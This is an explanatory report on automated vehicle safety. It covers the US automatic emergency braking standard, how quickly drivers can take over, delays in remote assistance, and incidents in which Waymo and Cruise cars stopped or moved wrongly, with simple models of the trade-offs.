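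The compliance date is still 1 September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years. The title of its announcement presents the extension as final, but the public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary. Manufacturers have also challenged the standard in court, but the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

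### The dispute over the US standard

Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard in 2024, arguing that it would cause more false braking. To avoid contact at 100 km/h, a car has to brake earlier, when it is less clear what will happen. Toyota pointed out that software can be made to allow for curves and parked cars but cannot determine what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen made the same point about pedestrians, who often change course to avoid a collision.

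The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, simulated a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction. The car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid hitting the pedestrian. A human driver behind it could not react that fast, so the Alliance expected rear-end crashes.

NHTSA replied that these arguments were largely speculative. The simulation showed what could happen behind a car that brakes suddenly, but not that cars would brake falsely more often under the standard. The agency believed that well-designed systems could avoid false braking, for example by using overlapping sensors and updating their assessment as the car gets closer. It also planned to keep handling faulty systems through investigations and recalls.

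Neither NHTSA nor the manufacturers had measured the disputed rate of false braking. NHTSA's cost-benefit analysis assumed that this rate would stay the same as in current cars, which the manufacturers doubted. The manufacturers gave no figures either, though they are best placed to collect them from their own cars. Recalls are also a slow remedy. NHTSA took more than two years to move the CR-V and Accord investigation past its first stage, while the cars stayed on the road. In its November 2026 proposal, the agency asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

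NHTSA's stronger argument is that it expects the standard's benefits to be 17 to 21 times its costs. Even at 17 times, extra rear-end crashes would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the costs outweighed them. In Cicchino's early data, the added crashes equaled about 40% of those prevented.

Toyota and Volkswagen proposed a compromise that would let the car touch the target at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that this would lead to an additional 2,192 minor, 31 moderate and 3 serious injuries and 1 death among pedestrians each year, and would lose 4.9% of the pedestrian benefits. The allowance might be worth having if it greatly reduced false braking, but nobody has shown that it would.

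### Which error costs more

Missed braking usually does more harm than false braking because it leads directly to a crash, while false braking causes a crash only if someone behind fails to stop. Of the 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord, 31 (2.4%) alleged a crash, as did 3 of the 475 reports (0.6%) about the Insight and Passport. The share of all false braking events that end in a crash is probably lower, since drivers whose cars were hit have more reason to file a report.

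Suppose that 2.4% of false stops cause a rear-end crash, and that each such crash is as bad as the one correct braking would have prevented. A miss then does about 42 times as much harm as a false alarm, so under the threshold formula given earlier, the car should brake if the chance of a real hazard is above 2.3%. If only 0.6% of false stops cause a crash, the threshold drops to about 0.6%. It is lower still if the hazard is a pedestrian, because pedestrians are more likely to be hurt. According to NHTSA's figures, a pedestrian hit by a car at no more than 5 mph has a 75% chance of a minor injury and a 5% chance of a worse one. When one car runs into another at a relative speed of 10 mph, the chance of a minor injury is about 22%.

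No manufacturer could sell a car that braked at the 2.3% threshold, because about 42 of every 43 hard stops near it would be unnecessary. Drivers would learn to override the system or, where the law allows, switch it off, and it would then miss every hazard. The calculation leaves this out because it treats each stop separately. It still suggests that giving the two errors equal weight is wrong by a wide margin.

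Following traffic can change the balance of risk between false and missed braking from one second to the next. On an empty road, a false stop does little more than frighten the people in the car. But if a car travelling at 100 km/h makes a full emergency stop at 8 m/s², a car one second behind at the same speed will hit it at a relative speed of about 43 km/h, assuming the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. With a two-second gap, they do not collide. A heavy lorry that brakes less strongly would need more room.

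The duration of false braking matters just as much. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second and then releases the brakes, it loses about 14 km/h. By the time the driver behind reacts, the gap has shrunk from 28 metres to 23, which leaves plenty of room to slow down. A car that keeps checking whether the hazard is real while it brakes can therefore make many of its false alarms nearly harmless without delaying its response to real hazards.

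Higher speed makes false alarms more likely, because the car must decide to brake earlier, but it also makes misses worse. A car that fails to brake for stationary traffic at 100 km/h hits it with four times the energy it would have at 50. The harm of a false stop grows much less with speed. In the same example at 50 km/h, with the following car still one second behind, the rear-end collision would happen at about 38 km/h instead of 43. The case for braking on weak evidence therefore remains strong at motorway speeds if the obstacle is stationary and the road behind is clear. It is weakest in dense, fast traffic, where a needless full stop can cause a serious crash and the driver ahead may be about to move out of the way.

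## Whether people can respond in time

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works whether or not the driver is paying attention. Many other automated systems need a person to take the wheel or answer a question, which helps only if the person can do it in the time available. Most of the evidence is about people in the driver's seat, and much less is public about the remote workers who help driverless cars.

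### How long drivers take

The usual starting point is the meta-analysis *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the takeover request, or from the appearance of the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

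Some of that range reflects how much time the drivers had. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, mostly those with a crash no more than 8 seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was little or no danger. People with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a driver who took over slowly may have been able to do it faster.

What the driver was doing beforehand also matters. The table gives average differences between pairs of conditions within the same study.

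| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request by sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s faster |

(The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each.)

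The large gap between handheld and hands-free tasks suggests that much of the delay is physical. A driver holding a phone has to put it down and move both arms before steering.

Practice probably makes these averages too low for ordinary owners. In most of the studies, each driver took part in several trials, and people respond about a second faster with practice. An owner's first urgent request may come after months of uneventful driving. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the averages leave out participants who never responded.

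However, nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and drivers may feel less need to hurry. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives an average response time of only 1.14 seconds, calculated from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. But those drivers were probably test drivers watching for failures, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would respond.

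### Planning for the slow drivers

Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a small simulator study, nine drivers who received only a sound had a median takeover time of 2.76 seconds but a mean of 3.78 seconds, because a few slow responses raised the mean.

To choose a time budget, a designer needs to know how much individual drivers differ. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds in the meta-analysis measures the spread among the 520 averages, not among individual drivers. Liang and colleagues list figures for the drivers in single experiments. In one, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds.

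The table below comes from fitting those two numbers with a lognormal curve, a common model for data with a long upper tail. The distances are for a car travelling at 100 km/h.

| Time allowed | Drivers who have not yet responded | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 s (the average) | 41% | 100 m |
| 5 s | 18% | 139 m |
| 7 s | 5% | 194 m |
| 10 s | 0.8% | 278 m |
| 14 s | 0.1% | 389 m |

If the designer allows only the average response time, two in five drivers will be late. Covering 99.9% of drivers requires twice as much time as covering 95%. With a 10-second allowance, a fleet that issued 10,000 requests a day would still have about 80 late drivers. A symmetrical bell curve of response times with the same mean and spread would underestimate this, putting the share of drivers who miss the 10-second deadline at about 1 in 5,600 instead of 1 in 125.

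The drivers in that experiment were in no immediate danger, so they might have moved faster in an emergency. But a curve of this kind cannot account for a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that such extreme cases may be the ones that cause crashes, and that their data cannot establish what time budget would be safe.

### Touching the controls and driving well

Researchers often stop timing the driver's response when the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. At that point the driver has started to act, but may still be working out what is going on.

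For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers whose cars controlled speed and steering under the driver's supervision. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

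It is unclear whether the drivers did worse than the software would have done, because the gap was already shrinking and there is no record of what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. But in many cases the danger lasts at least a second after the driver takes control, so a designer would be wrong to treat it as over at that point.

Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, reviewed 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and somewhat more crashes. A sudden hazard could cause both the quick response and the crash, so the correlation doesn't prove that responding quickly causes crashes. The two meta-analyses also have conflicting results on urgency. Urgent requests were associated with 36.7% longer takeover times in the newer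 one, but with shorter times in the older one.

Researchers who recommend a time budget usually leave the driver plenty of time after the first touch. On average, drivers in the ten studies for which Liang and colleagues could make the calculation needed 2.65 seconds to make that touch, and the recommended budget left them another 6 seconds. Even that may be too little, because in eight of the eleven studies Liang and colleagues list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. The average therefore partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test.

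A driver who gets a very early warning and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Why attention fades

Suppose a car needs help once in 1,000 hours and its driver glances at the road every 10 seconds. The driver will glance about 360,000 times in a row without needing to act, whereas looking at a phone is usually rewarding straight away. The Tempe operator was in much the same position.

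As automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and take over when they need to. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating alerts, cites the researcher Endsley's term for this, the "automation conundrum". It also describes experiments by Merat and colleagues, in which drivers looked less at the centre of the road and became more tired as the level of automation rose. Drivers using automation also responded to critical events much later than people driving manually, even when they heard a takeover request.

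Watching the road does not ensure that a driver is ready to take over. In *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2025), drivers on a monotonous automated trip yawned, blinked slowly and partly closed their eyes. Some who kept looking ahead for long periods also seemed relaxed or tired. These signs decreased when a conversational program talked to the drivers, but this does not show that they would have taken over any better.

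Better automation can still make a car safer overall, because the driver has fewer failures to catch. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Failures per 10,000 km | Share the driver misses | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

In the middle row, the software fails one-tenth as often as in the first, yet the car is slightly more dangerous because the driver has stopped watching. The car is safest in the last row, but the driver contributes almost nothing to that safety. A designer therefore can't measure how well drivers catch an early prototype's failures and assume they will do as well with the finished product.

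### The UN's ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's input. Drivers may activate them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

The car must keep checking that the driver is available, based on at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Without them it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds it must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". Any film or game on the car's own screen must stop when the request begins. This does not stop the driver from using a phone, though, and handheld devices caused one of the longest delays in the meta-analysis.

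| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| From the start | Keep driving; it may slow down but normally may not stop |
| By 4 s | Make the warning stronger |
| At 10 s or later | Begin a stopping manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Flash its hazard lights and aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² |

The car waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, and the driver can still take over after that. If the car has a severe fault, it may start stopping immediately.

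When a handover to the driver is planned, for instance at a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before that point. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it must issue the request at least 524 metres ahead.

A sudden hazard may be much less than ten seconds away. The regulation therefore has a separate rule for any collision that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². The car must then brake as hard as necessary, up to its full ability, to avoid the crash or make it less severe. For a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h, the rule applies from about 130 metres away, or 3.6 seconds before impact. The car doesn't have to wait for the ten seconds to run out, and its automated driving system may delay switching off until the danger has passed.

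Uber's software paused when hard braking was needed, whereas the UN rule uses a similar measure to trigger braking.

The regulation sets a default action, so if the driver responds late, the car normally stops instead of crashing. In the earlier example, this would happen to about 1 in 125 of the drivers who had been reading. The regulation does less to ensure that the driver is ready. During a request, the car may hand over control once the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road or the mirrors, which someone can do before understanding the traffic. The handover is not allowed to switch off AEB, which helps.

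A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) may soon narrow the regulation's scope by exempting lane-keeping systems approved under the new UN rules for automated driving.

### Delays in remote assistance

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how they use remote workers to help driverless cars. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* gives their answers, including how long data take to travel one way between the car and the worker.

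| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, workers in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, workers abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Markey's office argues that such delays could be dangerous, citing research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving unsafe. But most of these workers do not drive the car, except at Tesla, where they can drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. The office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

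Delay on the way to the worker makes the picture out of date, and delay on the way back makes the worker's answer arrive late. For example, a car approaching at 54 km/h would be 4.5 metres closer than it appears on a screen that lags by 300 milliseconds.

Both delays are probably small compared with the time a person needs to understand the scene. If a worker took 6 seconds to open the request, look at the video and choose an answer, then by Waymo's figures the reply would arrive after 6.3 seconds from the US and 6.5 seconds from abroad. A car moving at 54 km/h would travel nearly 100 metres in 6.5 seconds, and the network delay would account for only 7.5 of them.

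The published figures cover only network delay, not the worker's thinking time or any wait for a free worker. That wait can grow quickly when many cars request help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. With delays of several seconds, remote assistance cannot be part of an emergency stop. The companies told Markey that their cars can drive safely without remote assistance. Several added that their cars are often designed to go to a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they can't reach a worker in time.

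### Who has the final say

All the companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system can reject a worker's suggestion, and Zoox said its car would not follow guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk.

The software can catch some of a worker's mistakes. If the worker tells the car to pull forward and the lidar detects a wall, the software has good evidence that the worker is wrong. But cars request help mainly when their own evidence is unclear, so the software is least able to catch mistakes on the questions it needs the worker to answer.

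All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars get help. That number matters even if the workers are very accurate. With an error rate of 1%, a fleet that sends 100 questions a day would get one wrong answer a day, and a fleet that sends 10,000 would get 100. Outsiders don't know the error rate either.

### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of those wrong answers. The findings are preliminary. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop.

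An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After one more vehicle had passed, the worker answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

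Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the worker outdated information, and whether the worker had a US driving licence. According to the NTSB, the worker was in Novi, Michigan, so the longer connection delay for Waymo's overseas staff and its policy of accepting foreign licences from them are unlikely explanations. The NTSB does not give the response time or explain why the worker wrongly answered "No", but answering faster would not have made the answer correct.

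The car was also under very little time pressure. It was standing still, and waiting would mainly have held up traffic, so it had time to treat the answer as evidence instead of permission. Suppose it was 90% sure that the bus was loading, and that workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After one "No", there is still a 16% chance that the bus is loading. If passing children illegally is 99 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should wait until that chance is below 1%. A second worker's "No" would reduce it to about 0.4%, but only if the two judged independently. Two people looking at the same unclear image could easily make the same mistake.

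Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. In October 2025 it said it had improved its systems, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication. In December, after Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update, a month before the Austin car passed the bus.

When the NTSB opened its investigation, Waymo defended its safety record around school buses and stressed that there had been no collisions. It called the inquiry a chance to offer "transparent insights into our safety-first approach", Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses* reports. Waymo said this before the NTSB published the worker's answer in March, and does not appear to have explained that answer publicly. The NTSB has since begun looking into another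 pass in Austin, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

School Bus Fleet notes that human drivers account for the vast majority of the thousands of violations Austin's school district has reported this school year, although there are far more human drivers on the road. Only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning was a Waymo. But that Waymo had already stopped correctly when it requested help, and it passed the bus illegally only after a person had answered.

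## Whether stopping is a safe default

Many designers would conclude from the school bus case in Austin that a machine should stop and stay stopped when it is uncertain.

Physics supports treating stopping as a safe default, because a stationary car has no kinetic energy. A two-tonne car has about 190 kilojoules at 50 km/h and about 8 at 10 km/h. Stopping is also simple for the software, since it requires working brakes but no correct prediction of what everyone nearby will do. And unlike a collision, a stop can be reversed once somebody has worked out what is going on.

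Most stops harm nobody. Even among the complaints about sudden braking in the Honda CR-V and Accord, only 2.4% alleged a crash.

The risk of a crash grows the longer a car stands in a traffic lane. Suppose that another vehicle comes up behind it every 5 seconds and that one driver in a million fails to notice the stopped car and hits it. A 10-second stop then has a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing a crash, and a 20-minute stop about 1 in 4,200. These figures are invented, and they leave out harm to people who are nowhere near the car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it.

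### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark on major routes, police directed traffic, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, and some blocked others.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains what happened. The company's cars already treated dark signals as four-way stops, where each driver halts and then takes a turn, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm its choice before it went. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

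Waymo eventually responded to cars stopping in the wrong places by suspending service in the area. It directed the whole fleet there to pull over and park in better places, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

Waymo did not say how many cars requested help, how long they waited or how many blocked a street. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could handle dark signals, but without those figures nobody outside the company can work out how often they failed.

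### When every car asks at once

A small model shows how a harmless check can bring a fleet to a halt. Its figures are illustrative and do not come from Waymo. A fleet has 600 cars and 10 remote workers. Each worker needs 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. A car waiting for an answer stands still and sends no other requests.

| | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
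|---|---|---|
| Each moving car asks | Once an hour | Once every 10 minutes |
| Requests per minute at first | 10 | 60 |
| Cars standing after 10 minutes | About 5 | About 250 |
| Cars standing after 30 minutes | About 5 | About 380 |
| Wait for a new request after 30 minutes | About 30 seconds | About 19 minutes |

On the ordinary evening, a worker is nearly always free, and an engineer who tested the check on one car would find that it takes half a minute and bothers hardly anyone. During the power cut, requests arrive three times as fast as the workers can answer them. The backlog stops growing only when so many cars are standing that the rest ask no more than 20 questions a minute. If N is the number of cars, λ the rate at which each moving car asks and μ the number of answers per minute, the number standing settles at

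N − μ/λ

This is 600 − 20/0.1, or 400 cars, each waiting about 20 minutes. At the earlier risk of 1 in 4,200 per stop, 400 stops have nearly a 10% chance of causing at least one crash, though gridlocked traffic may move too slowly for a serious one. Even if the lights came back on and the cars returned to requesting help once an hour, the workers would still need about half an hour to clear the backlog.

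The check fails because one event prompts all the cars' questions at once, so the cars need help most when the company's workers are busiest.

Hiring enough workers would be expensive. Twice as many would still leave 200 cars standing, and matching the initial demand would take three times as many. The original 10 workers could keep up if each car requested help only once every 40 minutes. A one-minute limit on waiting would also work. If cars then treated the junction as a four-way stop, fewer than 60 would be standing at any time. That default action looks reasonable here because the cars already did this at thousands of junctions.

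### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation checks. It had introduced them out of caution in its early days and said it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. An update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". The company also promised to revise its emergency plans with the city and to keep updating its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 people had taken.

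The software change deals with power cuts, but an earthquake or a flood could prompt a similar burst of questions for which the cars have no special information. Waymo will also need a general way to handle an overloaded queue.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has long written about classifying automated vehicles, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the jams exposed a gap in SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition. He wants the definition to include a minimum standard. Under SAE's scheme, a level 4 car must be able to reach that condition by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not.

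A minimum standard would force designers to decide where a car may wait for help, which matters more than whether it may wait. A new label would not have cleared the stopped cars from the streets of San Francisco.

Smith also suggested, as speculation, that the power cut might have taken down the wireless networks, or that the cars might have rejected everything the workers proposed. He had seen driverless-car companies manage their queues so badly that delays were longer than a shortage of workers would explain. Waymo's account fits an overloaded queue best, although it doesn't rule out the other explanations. Smith added that when robotaxis block one another, somebody may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. He thought Waymo should have been much more open about what went wrong.

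### Blocking an ambulance and missing a flare

A badly placed stop can cause worse harm than congestion. On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. According to NHTSA (2026), cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

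Morrison rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases". The agency told developers to make the problem a priority, called them to meetings by the end of the month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* adds that the agency has started work on national performance standards for these vehicles.

The letter gives no counts, names no company, and groups together two failures that need different fixes. A car that drives through a line of flares has failed to recognise the scene, but one that detects an approaching fire engine and stays in front of it may have recognised the scene and failed to act.

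Two earlier incidents in San Francisco, both involving Cruise robotaxis, show the difference. In April 2022, a fire engine on its way to a fire moved into the oncoming lane to pass a parked rubbish lorry and met an empty Cruise car. Wired reported that the car stayed there, although a human driver might have reversed, until a rubbish collector ran back to move the lorry. In January 2023, another Cruise car drove towards hoses that firefighters were using and stopped only when they smashed its front window.

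The first car should have moved, and the second should have stopped sooner. If a developer responds to NHTSA's letter by making its cars stop at any flashing light, fewer will drive over hoses, but more may block fire engines.

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 let local emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Sierra Daily News reports that cars must leave or stay out of the closed area, and that a company whose cars don't comply can have its permit restricted or suspended. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet away, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

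An order like this works well against failures of recognition, because the car no longer has to infer from smoke and cones that it should keep away. It does less for a car that has frozen, because an instruction to leave doesn't help if its software classifies every way out as unsafe. Someone also has to send the order, and the first ambulance may arrive before anyone has time to do so.

### Cars that should have stayed where they were

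Designers can overcorrect against stopping. Waymo had built its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and in autumn 2025 that feature sent some of them past stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, a car would stop, or begin to stop, for a bus with its red lights flashing. The software would then classify the car as possibly obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the way.

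The feature had existed for some time without causing this. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and as a result the software too often classified the car as being in the way. Police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. In November, the company updated its cars so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, and most of the violations had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

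Waymo cars had a longer series of failures in freeway construction zones. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its update improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

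It happened again in November, when three Waymos entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. About a day later, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280. The patrol was running a "traffic break", in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

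(The dates are uncertain. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, puts the two events on 5 and 6 November. The recall documents list three closed-lane incidents on 9 November, which fits better with KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on the 17th, where both happened "last week".)

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (quoted in ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company pointed out that nobody had been hurt, and it also suspended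 driverless freeway trips in its other cities.

Waymo then filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall documents record eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo has no permanent fix yet, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

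The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. According to NHTSA, as reported in 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a car may stop for an officer's signal and then fail to stay stopped. The signal still applies while the officer is hidden. Uber's software lost evidence about Herzberg in a similar way.

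| Fault | What the car did | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals, December 2025 | Waited in the road for confirmation | Hesitated |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Stopped or slowed, then drove on to clear the way | Wrongly proceeded |
| Flooded roads, recalled May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop | Wrongly proceeded |
| Freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | Drove in past signs or between cones | Wrongly proceeded |
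| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Entered and kept driving | Wrongly proceeded |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Tried to pass the police | Wrongly proceeded |
| Officer directing traffic, recalled November 2026 | Stopped, then failed to stay stopped | Wrongly proceeded |

(The flooding fault comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and concerns faster roads.)

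In six of the seven faults, a car went when it should have stopped or stayed away. That supports stopping as a default, but the list probably undercounts hesitation. Recalls deal with defects that could cause a crash, and a car that hesitates at a junction for five minutes seldom appears to have such a defect. People mostly hear about hesitation when hundreds of cars hesitate at once or one delays a fire engine.

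### The Cruise crash

In the worst case of a car moving when it should have stayed still, the car was pulling over, a manoeuvre designed to make a stop safer. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, trapping her underneath. It stopped, then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

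Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, had programmed its cars to respond according to the type of collision. After some collisions the car stayed where it was, and after others it moved to the side of the road to avoid being hit by another vehicle or blocking an ambulance. Critics of the jams in San Francisco wanted Waymo's cars to move out of traffic in the same way.

According to Cruise's recall filing, the software wrongly classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car. If that had been true, nobody would have been in front of the car or under it, and pulling over would have been sensible. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that a camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software did not recognise them as part of a person the car had just hit.

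Suppose that driving off with someone underneath does 1,000 times as much harm as standing in the lane for a few more minutes does on average. By the threshold formula given earlier, the car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 0.1%. The chance is much higher than that when the car has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer detect her. The software didn't account for this chance, because it had classified the crash as a side impact and treated that classification as certain.

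California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise had left the dragging out of its first crash report to NHTSA, which badly damaged its standing with regulators. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that the cars would stay stopped after a crash like this one. It estimated that the old software would have led to a crash with a similar risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that is right, even several million miles of test driving would probably not have exposed the fault.

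### The freezing robot problem

A car can also stop for too long because its planning software finds no safe way forward. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They studied robots that move through crowds, where a typical planner predicts where each person will walk and then looks for a path that avoids them all.

A robot's predictions of where people will move become less precise the further ahead they reach. It may predict someone's position to within half a metre one second ahead, but only to within 2 metres four seconds ahead. In a busy corridor, the areas that people might occupy soon overlap and cover the whole width. Every path forward then looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

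Suppose a robot must pass 10 people, and even on its best path the planner predicts a 10% chance of colliding with each of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through without a collision is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and no sensible designer would let the robot go. But real people step aside. If each person avoids 99% of the collisions the planner predicts, the risk per person falls to 0.1%, and the robot gets through about 99% of the time.

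It's tempting to think that better predictions of each person's path would solve this. Trautman and Krause argued that they would not. In a dense enough crowd, a planner that knew exactly where everybody would walk if the robot weren't there could still find no gap, because the gap opens only when the robot moves forward and people make room. The planner has to predict the people and the robot together. Roughly, their model gives each combination of paths a probability of

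p(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × p(path 1) × p(path 2) × …

Each p on the right is a separate prediction for one person or for the robot. The factor ψ is close to 1 when everyone keeps a reasonable distance and close to 0 when any two of them would be in nearly the same place at the same time. Multiplying by ψ makes collisions unlikely, so in the most likely combinations the robot and the people each give way a little. The robot then follows its own part of the most likely combination.

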